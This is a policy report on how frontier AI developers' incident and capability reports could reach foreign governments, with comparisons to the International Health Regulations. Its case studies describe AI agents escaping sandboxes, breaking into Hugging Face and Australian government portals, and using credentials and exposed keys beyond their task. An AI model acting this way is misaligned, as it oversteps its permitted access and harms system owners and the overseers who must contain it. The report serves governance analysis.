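# Routing AI developers' reports from domestic regulators to a national contact point for foreign states

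## The path from a developer's report to a warning to another state

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws in the European Union and California now require them to report certain dangers and accidents to a domestic public authority, but the danger may be in another country. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and how the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox.

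States have long warned each other about outbreaks and nuclear accidents, through offices such as the national focal points of the International Health Regulations. An outward notification is a warning of this kind, sent from one state to another or to an international body. A national contact point is the office a state names to send and receive such warnings at any hour. Governments have begun to agree on channels for AI too, including one between the United States and China for incidents. Developers also have duties to report, but hardly anyone has the job of deciding whether a report received by a European or Californian authority should become a warning to a third country, and of getting it there.

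### Frontier developers and the two kinds of report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's term is "provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and EU law presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU rules, assumed that the duties on such providers would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models may cross the threshold within a few years.

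A capability report is a developer's statement to a government that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred. Suppose a large frontier developer assesses a model that only its own staff use and concludes that the model could carry out a devastating cyberattack without human direction. The developer must send California a summary of that assessment, even though the model has harmed nobody and is not on sale.

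An incident report is a developer's statement that a model caused or nearly caused harm. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office.

When a developer reports an incident, an official can ask whether it happened and which countries it affected, because an incident has a date and usually a victim. A report of a capability is a claim about what a model would do in conditions that may never have arisen. To check it, the official has to repeat the developer's tests, or at least examine them closely. There is also no obvious list of foreign governments to warn, because it isn't clear whom the model might be used against.

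The Safety & Security Chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code does not require an incident report for a near miss. The developer must update its capability report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has weakened materially, so the developer decides whether the regulator hears of the near miss.

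### What the EU and California receive

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

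SB 53 directs both capability reports and incident reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which ordinarily handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its cybersecurity centre hosts the portal for these reports, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites submissions from the public as well as developers.

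The two agencies get very different material. The EU column below is based on the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI), which binds only the companies that sign it.

| | EU AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Capability report | A "Model Report" by the time the model goes on the EU market: its capabilities, the argument for accepting its risks, what would defeat that argument, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
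| Incident report | Dates, harm and victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the developer's response, what it recommends the authorities do, and a root-cause analysis | The date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether internal use was involved |

An official in Brussels therefore starts with something close to a technical file, while one in California starts with a summary whose contents the statute leaves to the developer. But California's duty covers models that a company keeps in-house. The EU requires a Model Report when a model is placed on the market, so a model that never reaches the market doesn't need one, although the report on an earlier model must outline how more advanced ones may differ. For publicly released models, California relies on transparency reports that developers publish on their own websites, which summarize the risk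 assessments and are redacted to protect trade secrets and security.

California and the EU also define a reportable incident differently. California's "critical safety incident" covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over a billion dollars of damage; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the last can happen without harm. The AI Act's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, and the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. The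 Hugging Face intrusion showed weaknesses in both definitions. California said the intrusion did not meet its threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU rules did cover it but may miss later intrusions, while Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably excludes it. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the matter because it deals with high-risk AI systems under a different article (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

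### Five tasks between the report and the warning

Turning a developer's report into a warning at a foreign government's duty desk involves five tasks: receiving the report, assessing it technically, clearing it for release, deciding whether to notify the other state, and sending the warning.

*Receiving* starts with whatever the developer submits and ends with a dated record that is complete enough for somebody to judge. The laws provide for this task best, and the European Commission has a form for it (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). But a receiving agency needs more than a portal, because it may learn of an incident that nobody has formally reported. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but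 had no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The agency needs a way to open a file in such cases. It also has to sort urgent reports from routine ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists this triage among the design choices that California faces at the start of implementation.

In *judging*, the assessing agency uses that record and any further evidence it can get to determine whether the report is accurate, how serious the danger is, and whether it could cross a border, and states how sure it is. This agency may or may not be the one that received the report. After the Hugging Face report, the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A first report will often contain too little information to support any finding, and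 the agency then has to go back to the developer while the danger, if it is real, continues.

*Clearing* means turning the report and the finding into a text that may lawfully and safely leave the government, or refusing to do so. The Act's confidentiality rules cover everything the AI Office obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. A precise account of how a model defeats a common security product would also help attackers as much as defenders, so somebody has to work out how much detail a foreign government needs to act.

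*Deciding* means using the finding and the cleared text to determine whether to send a warning, who should receive it, and how urgent it is. The official responsible needs authority more than expertise, because approving a warning means telling foreign governments that a domestic company's product is dangerous, possibly on incomplete evidence. Some older systems limit the official's discretion with a decision instrument, a fixed set of questions whose answers determine whether the state must notify.

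*Sending* begins with the decision to warn another state and ends only when an office abroad has acknowledged the message and knows whom to ask about it. The sender needs a staffed desk, current addresses and a way to prove that the message is genuine, but does not need to know how AI models are tested.

The steps don't have to happen in a fixed order. Lawyers can begin clearing a text while engineers are still testing, and a question from abroad may go all the way back to the developer. The work requires different enough skills that no single agency needs to have them all. Few offices employ both people who can test a model for dangerous abilities and people who answer a secure line at any hour, and a state that already has either team has little reason to build a second. However, every handover takes time and loses detail, and an officer who has never seen the evidence will struggle with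 the first question a foreign government asks. A state can limit these problems without moving all the work into a single agency if it keeps handovers few and names the recipient of each output in advance.

Governments have already assigned evaluation and enforcement to different bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the bodies that govern AI in the European Union and nineteen states that host no frontier developer. Almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds. Of the 31 bodies that governments have created or proposed specifically for AI, four have or would have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

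### How complete the reporting duties are

The same survey provides the best available count of how far the law has settled even the first task. Schwab and colleagues divide a duty to report serious incidents into four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend such a duty. Most name an addressee but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Six state a deadline in hours or days. The others use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to later rules, or give no usable deadline. Nineteen of the 27 set no consequence for failing to report.

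Only three provisions set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU law, and the third governs the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the most important duty for frontier models, is not among them because it requires reports "without undue delay", which sets no date after which a provider is in breach. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty in force for providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty, and none of the twenty has a binding duty to report near misses.

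Gaps in domestic reporting rules also affect any later warning to another state. If the law does not define what triggers a report, one developer may reasonably report an accident that another would not, and an agency cannot infer anything from the absence of a report. Some states also rely on a reporting channel from another field. South Korea's only incident-reporting provision is voluntary guidance for financial companies to report to their supervisor, so a report made under it goes to an office that oversees banks and insurers. That office would have to recognise the report's importance to other countries and find someone to pass it to.

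The survey leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and all defence and national security law. It also does not cover duties to warn other states. Its most relevant finding is that each duty requires one actor to report on what it controls, and none of the instruments creates a body to bring the reports together. If the same failure appeared in several companies' models, no office at home or abroad would be responsible for noticing it.

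In the EU, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter wrote that the AI Office would receive "unique information" about developers' risk management. They advised the Office to use this information to engage far more actively with other jurisdictions, while taking trade secrets and security into account. Their advice does not make anyone responsible for sending a warning.

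New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting frontier-AI laws that require incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Both new laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 and define an incident essentially as California does. California may widen its reporting duty again, since a press release from the Governor on 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends broader incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Yet no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out. The reports go to state governments, but the federal government conducts foreign relations.

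## How news of AI incidents and discoveries crossed borders in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show how foreign governments learned of AI incidents and discoveries when almost no one was responsible for telling them. OpenAI was the developer in two, and the third concerns discoveries about encryption. The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is the best documented, because the minister responsible released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

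### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, describes an incident involving an experimental model. OpenAI never meant to release the model, which lacked some of the safeguards of its public products. In June, while training and evaluating it, the company asked it to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI sets such questions to train models to find and analyse published statistics, but this model had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to OpenAI, the model found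 a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own.

This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, so reports giving either date are correct. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which matches neither the documents nor OpenAI's account and is probably an error.

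Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access at the time. OpenAI found it only because its agents breached Hugging Face in July, after which it searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. Its security team had documented the Medicare case internally by 12 August, but the company took another 29 days to write to Services Australia. It waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, OpenAI conceded that it had botched the handling (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

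OpenAI spent four weeks preparing its account, which was still wrong, or at least incomplete, on an important point. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. There is a case for investigating first, since a vague warning can waste the recipient's time, but Services Australia needed to know about the credentials early because an agency has to replace stolen credentials before somebody uses them.

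Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agrees with OpenAI about when it sent the notice, but objects to the delay and the route. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", he told reporters, and even then the company wrote only to a public mailbox (Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026)). The mailbox is for members of the public to report security weaknesses. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said someone checks it once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes.

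The table below combines Information Age's timeline with two other accounts. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates on which OpenAI told the other agencies. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the Guardian's reporting on two of Services Australia's contacts, with the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and with OpenAI on 22 September.

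| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's review finds the access | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public inbox; it also tells the Victorian health department about a separate case | Nobody at Services Australia yet |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
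| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the weakness is real | Technology executives at Services Australia |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber intelligence agency |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the New South Wales crime statistics bureau about its case | No further office in the Medicare case |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and office, and the AI Safety Institute |
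| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details; OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | No new office, but officials now understand what the model did |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public from New York; OpenAI tells the Institute of Health and Welfare about its case | The public |

OpenAI's emailed warning arrived on 10 September, sat unread for almost 36 hours, and was not checked until after the weekend. Services Australia already had a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock, the kind of staffed desk a national contact point needs, but the warning went to a different address. The centre's analysts spent the night of 14 September on the case.

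Services Australia tested its portal and established within five days of the email whether it had a weakness. But it could not work out alone what the model had done there, because OpenAI held the records of the run. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, yet Services Australia reportedly did not ask for details until 22 September. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing that day. The AI Safety Institute, which might have known what to ask a developer, did not hear of the case until nine days after the email.

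Contact at a higher level did not help. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by then, but Altman may not have known. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. The company and the government each controlled some of the information and had no agreed procedure for releasing it.

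OpenAI's review found activity at four Australian bodies, two federal and two state, and the company wrote to them one at a time over two weeks. In Victoria, its agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey totals and system settings. In New South Wales, a model used credentials supplied by a public crime map to obtain configuration data and logs. No Australian office received a notice covering all four cases. A national contact point could have linked the four cases on 10 September and asked whether there were more.

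OpenAI told the Institute of Health and Welfare last, on the day of Albanese's announcement. It had judged that the agents' activity there fell below its own disclosure threshold, because what they downloaded appeared to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. The failed attempt was arguably a near miss, and OpenAI alone decided that it did not require a warning.

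No US agency appears in this chain. If Albanese is right that there was no notification at all before 10 September, no US authority had warned Australia by then. No later US warning appears in his account or in the timeline of the documents. US authorities may have had nothing to pass on, because neither SB 53 nor federal law clearly required OpenAI to report a break-in that injured nobody.

No government on the American side is known to have performed any of the five tasks between a report and a warning. OpenAI judged the evidence, chose what to disclose and decided whom to tell. It also sent the message, but to an inbox where nobody was expecting it, and Services Australia does not seem to have asked any questions for twelve days. Australian officials had to receive and judge a report that no other authority had examined.

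The two sides do not fully agree on what the model did, and outsiders have questioned whether it hacked anything. According to Bot Mutiny, journalists at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal. They found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access, and that the portal's own code sent statistical queries to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have done what the portal instructed any visitor's browser to do. The files that Albanese said it had written may have been chart images, which the portal had generated for every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record's journalists that he did not yet know whether to call it a hack.

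OpenAI's later statement considerably weakens this explanation. The company wrote that the model ran commands, retrieved credentials and reviewed source code, none of which a guest needs to do to read a chart, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its model's misconduct. Still, neither OpenAI nor the government has released the logs, and the finding that the model saw no personal records rests largely on OpenAI's own review. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". Australia is investigating whether OpenAI broke the law.

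The dispute matters for any duty to notify, because under a rule that applied only to "unauthorised access", a company could have spent weeks arguing about guest permissions before it had to tell anybody. A rule that applied when a developer finds that its model has acted outside its instructions on a foreign government's system would have required a warning in August, whether or not the access was authorised.

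OpenAI has promised a taskforce of outside local experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. The company also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent review, which would have avoided the eight-week delay between the access and its discovery. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A direct line between OpenAI and Canberra would probably have solved most of the problem in this case, but it would do little for a country without one, or when Canberra has never dealt with the developer.

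### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face made its breach public, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later, as Smalley and Greig report. By then any government could read about the breach in the news, but only the two companies had the technical evidence.

OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, reported the breach to Brussels. California officials said the company did not have to report it to the state.

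OpenAI's report to the EU partly served the purpose of a US notification to a foreign authority, without any American agency having to handle it. This was possible because the EU has rules for developers that operate in its market, wherever they are based, and an office that can question them. When the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, it could open an investigation. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing, but the agency would have had no comparable rules to rely on if OpenAI had withdrawn the offer.

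The AI Office received the report and began to assess it. EU rules did not then require anyone to decide whether other governments needed the report, clear a version for them, or send it. Warning other governments could have been useful even after the breach was in the news, because by 12 August OpenAI knew that its models had entered systems elsewhere, including a foreign government's. An authority investigating the Hugging Face breach could have asked OpenAI which other organisations its review had found, and in which countries. If the AI Office had asked this in mid-August and telephoned the Australian government with the answer, Australia might have learned of the Medicare access up to four weeks earlier.

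In the September 2026 brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses the Hugging Face case to argue that existing regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other companies learn from them. The investigations that followed the breach were voluntary and limited in scope. They produced some concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. The EU does not require an independent external investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn.

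The brief makes seven recommendations, and several would have changed the Australian case too. One would include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, such as the Medicare access. Another would make near misses reportable, which would probably have covered the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve. OpenAI could reconstruct the June access in August only because records of the run still existed.

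The brief also calls for more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell whose agent did what. A website's owner may see strange requests in its logs without knowing that an AI agent sent them or which company runs it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked OpenAI to swarms of agents that probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its own review. Without attribution, a victim's government does not know which developer to question or which foreign authority to call.

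GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly, is harder to apply across borders. Albanese said that Australia's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That gives a developer's lawyers a reason to object when an engineer wants to send preliminary findings to a foreign government. California could promise not to penalise a company for what it reports to the state, but it cannot promise that Australian prosecutors will ignore the same facts if they receive them. A safe harbour for reports that might be passed to other states would need some agreement between the states involved.

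The remaining two recommendations are independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and plans to fix the failures, with follow-up and lessons shared across the industry. All seven deal with exchanges between a developer, its regulator and other companies, so a regulator could adopt all of them and still have no duty to warn another country.

### The cryptographic discoveries

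The third case concerns a capability. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although it expects the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

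Publication gave every government the same evidence at the same time. Anthropic in effect cleared the material itself by deciding that it could be public, and nobody had to choose which foreign states to tell. Expert judgement was also available very quickly. The panel's assessment is dated November, so it came out no later than the day the papers did, which suggests that its members had seen the results in advance. A government without its own cryptographers could rely on the panel or on NIST. But publication is suitable only for results that are safe to make public. Publishing a working attack on encryption in everyday use would help criminals at least as much as foreign ministries.

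That second kind of problem arose in the same week. US officials urged a faster switch to newer cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discoveries and said they were separate from Anthropic's lattice work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). NIST's statement of confidence is therefore no reassurance about the unpublished discoveries, because it covers only the lattice results.

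Both governments evidently knew, and their public statements were compatible. It is unclear which learned first, or whether one told the other or both heard from the discoverers. The British centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which has exchanged intelligence with its American counterpart for decades, so they had a secure route long before anyone wrote a reporting law for AI. Australia's Signals Directorate belongs to the same partnership, but that did not help in the Medicare case, where there is no sign that the American side had a report to send.

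Somebody must have judged the unpublished discoveries serious enough to act on, and the advice was deliberately released without the method. The public advice may have been all that most other governments received. They could switch to newer systems faster, but they could not check how urgent the switch was or which systems to replace first. A confidential notification to foreign governments could have given that information to the officials who needed it without publishing the attack method.

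### Incidents that stayed out of sight

All three cases became public, so they are not a random sample. The two OpenAI cases are also not independent, since the company found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face breach prompted it to look. A developer that never searched its old runs would have had nothing to disclose, and its record would have looked better.

GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had compromised at least three organisations. It has not named them, so outsiders cannot tell which countries they are in or whether the governments there know. Transluce found that agents had made crude hacking attempts against the US Education Department and Library and Archives Canada. Officials in both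 countries reported no sign of compromise.

The missing cases could make the system look better or worse than it is. A report that an official filed and forgot would leave no public trace, and neither would a phone call that reached the right office the same afternoon. The three known cases show that a warning can spend weeks inside a company and then days in an unattended inbox, but not how often that happens or how many reports domestic agencies have received and never passed on.

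## How health authorities route outbreak reports through a single focal point

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that someone checked once a day. Health ministries have a better channel for reporting dangerous outbreaks. The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind nearly all states to rules for sharing news of health dangers through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The regulations require each state to name a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.

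The rules took their present form in 2005, after the 2003 SARS epidemic exposed the weakness of an older system built around a short list of diseases. They now cover any event that could spread disease across borders, including chemical and radiological events. They have applied since 2007, long enough for researchers to measure how well officials judge events and what delays their notifications.

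### From the first patients to the WHO

An outbreak usually comes to light when a doctor or laboratory notices something unusual and tells the local health authority, which informs the national authorities. They then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, according to *IHR Brief 2*, a short guide to the Regulations. If they find that the event may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The threshold is low because the emergency only has to be possible. The WHO's director-general decides whether it exists.

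The notification must go through the focal point, but another office may have judged the event. Under WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, the focal point must notify the WHO, answer its questions, and pass its advice to the relevant parts of the national government. A state may also have its focal point judge events, but this is not mandatory. Of the five tasks between a report and a warning, the Regulations therefore assign the focal point only the sending, and each state chooses who judges, clears and decides.

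The message goes to one of six WHO regional offices. WHO staff verify and assess the event themselves and then inform other states, as WHO's *Acute public health events assessed by the Alert and Response Operations teams* (2020) describes. They can post it on the Event Information Site, a secure website for focal points. WHO may also issue a public notice, usually after the secure posting, according to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*. On 20 November 2026, for example, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* carried a notice about Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Nigeria. A health ministry therefore needs only one address to warn almost 200 governments.

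The WHO also sends questions to the focal point. If it hears of a suspected outbreak from another source, it can ask the focal point to confirm the report. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), the protocol for the British focal point, allows 24 hours for an answer or at least an acknowledgement. The WHO must also offer to help the state assess the danger. Before governments amended the Regulations in 2024, the WHO *could* tell other states what it knew if the state refused this offer and the risk was great enough. Under the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), it "should" do so, taking the state's views into account. This makes the WHO more likely to inform other states when a government stays silent.

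When officials have too little information to complete an assessment, the amended Regulations encourage them to keep the WHO advised and to consult it. The WHO may not make what it learns generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, one of which is a declared emergency. Officials can therefore consult outside experts about a doubtful report before anyone decides whether to notify the WHO formally.

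### The four questions of Annex 2

The decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations consists of four questions. A single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype requires notification without going through the questions. Officials must always apply the questions to certain other diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. They should also apply them to anything else that could be of international concern, even if the cause is unknown.

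The questions are:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Under WHO's *Annex 2 Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a state must notify WHO of an event if it answers yes to at least two of the questions in the flow chart. Otherwise, the flow chart ends in a box marked "Not notified at this stage", and officials reassess the event when they learn more.

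In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) presented focal points around the world with a fictional cluster of severe pneumonia that resembled SARS and had killed health-care workers. Confirmed SARS would be notifiable automatically, but nobody had confirmed it in this scenario, so officials had to go through the questions that determine whether an event is notifiable.

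Health workers have died, so the impact is serious. A SARS-like illness that kills hospital staff is also plainly unusual. The focal points hardly disagreed on either point, and the two together are enough to require the state to notify.

International spread was much harder to judge, and fewer than 60% of the focal points agreed on any one answer. A virus like this could spread around the world, but the examples in Annex 2 emphasize the circumstances of an outbreak more than the properties of the germ. Some officials may have concluded that only an imminent risk counts. Answers on travel and trade restrictions also varied, since these depend on how other governments react. Even so, more than three quarters of the focal points and a panel of experts concluded that the event was notifiable. If the instrument had required a "yes" on international spread, the notification could have been delayed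 while officials argued about the least certain part of the case.

Notification is faster for diseases on the automatic list. On 15 November 2025, the WHO learned that a person in the United States had caught an H5 influenza virus, a type that normally infects birds. Five days later, sequencing at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified it as H5N5, which nobody had reported in a human before, according to WHO's *Avian #Influenza #H5N5* (2025). Officials could notify the WHO before the virus was fully identified because they already knew enough to place it in a notifiable category.

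### How well officials answer the questions

Two studies have tested Annex 2. Haustein and colleagues, commissioned by the WHO, invited 193 focal points to judge ten short fictitious events, and 142 did so between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven experts judged the same events, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them supported it. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used real events. One investigator applied the annex's questions to 175 past outbreaks and other disease events, using only what people had known at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which of the events had been of international concern.

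| | Haustein and colleagues | Edelstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied Annex 2 | 142 focal points | One investigator |
| Events | Ten invented | 175 real |
| Notifiable events correctly identified | 4 of 5 (median focal point) | 44 of 46 |
| Other events correctly left out | 2 of 4 (median focal point) | 49 of 129 |

In both studies, Annex 2 caught most of the dangerous events but also flagged many harmless ones. Of the 124 historical events it flagged, 80 turned out not to matter internationally. Edelstein and colleagues think this is the right tradeoff while notifications remain rare, because missing a pandemic does far more harm than checking a false alarm. They warn that checking could become a burden if states used Annex 2 much more often.

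Notifications have been rare. Kohl, Arthur and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, counted 24 events that the United States reported on the WHO's secure site in about four and a half years, roughly one every two months. Half involved influenza.

About 64% of focal points broke the instrument's two-yes rule at least once, affecting 15% of all their assessments. Across the nine events to which the rule applied, officials found at least two criteria met in 71% of assessments but judged the event notifiable in only 66%. Letting officials overrule the instrument makes it harder to enforce, but in this experiment their departures from the rule helped to screen out false alarms. Had they followed it strictly, the median focal point would have correctly excluded only one of the four harmless events, without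 catching significantly more of the dangerous ones.

Focal points disagreed most where the instrument left a word undefined. On four of the ten events, only 54% to 60% of them chose the most common answer. One of the four was a moderate rise in dengue fever, and Annex 2 doesn't give a number of cases at which a rise becomes serious. Another was an infection that resisted every antibiotic. Officials agreed that it was serious but split over whether it was unexpected, since drug resistance had been growing for years. The same dispute could arise over an AI model, because a dangerous new ability may be serious even if forecasters predicted it.

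The historical study found that answers to the first two questions were also the worst predictors of what happened later. The investigator's answer matched the experts' judgment in hindsight in only 50% of cases for seriousness and 58% for unusualness. It matched in 81% of cases for international spread and 96% for travel or trade restrictions, though the last figure may be high only because few outbreaks lead to restrictions. In the pneumonia example, officials agreed easily on seriousness and unusualness but argued about spread. Easy agreement among officials is therefore poor evidence that their answers are accurate.

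Practice using Annex 2 seems to help a little. Focal points agreed more with the experts if they used it more often or were in richer countries, but together these two factors explained only 15% of the variation in scores. Almost a fifth of respondents had not used Annex 2 in the previous year.

Neither study could test what governments do when their own trade or reputation is at stake. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information about real events, and they doubt that the instrument is the cause. Officials at a focal point may know that an event is notifiable but still need permission to report it.

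### One channel for a divided government

*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) found that 79% of the states that responded worldwide put their focal point inside the health ministry. This arrangement is harder where regional governments run public health, because the people who first see an outbreak do not work for the national government, which must report it.

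The United Kingdom's focal point is a team in the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which acts for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as well as the Overseas Territories and Crown Dependencies. No other body should send communications under the International Health Regulations (IHR) directly to the WHO. A Scottish health agency that finds a worrying outbreak must discuss it with UKHSA and share all the information it has. UKHSA takes calls day and night and asks callers with urgent news to follow up in writing.

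UKHSA leads the assessment and makes the judgement with the health authorities of the territory concerned. It then drafts the notification with its disease specialists and gives the WHO the reasons for its conclusion. The people who will answer the WHO's questions have therefore worked on the evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care, the ministry responsible for health policy, must approve the notification before it goes to the WHO. The ministry must also give approval before the focal point informally tells the WHO about an event below the threshold. The time the ministry takes to approve a notification counts towards the 24-hour limit.

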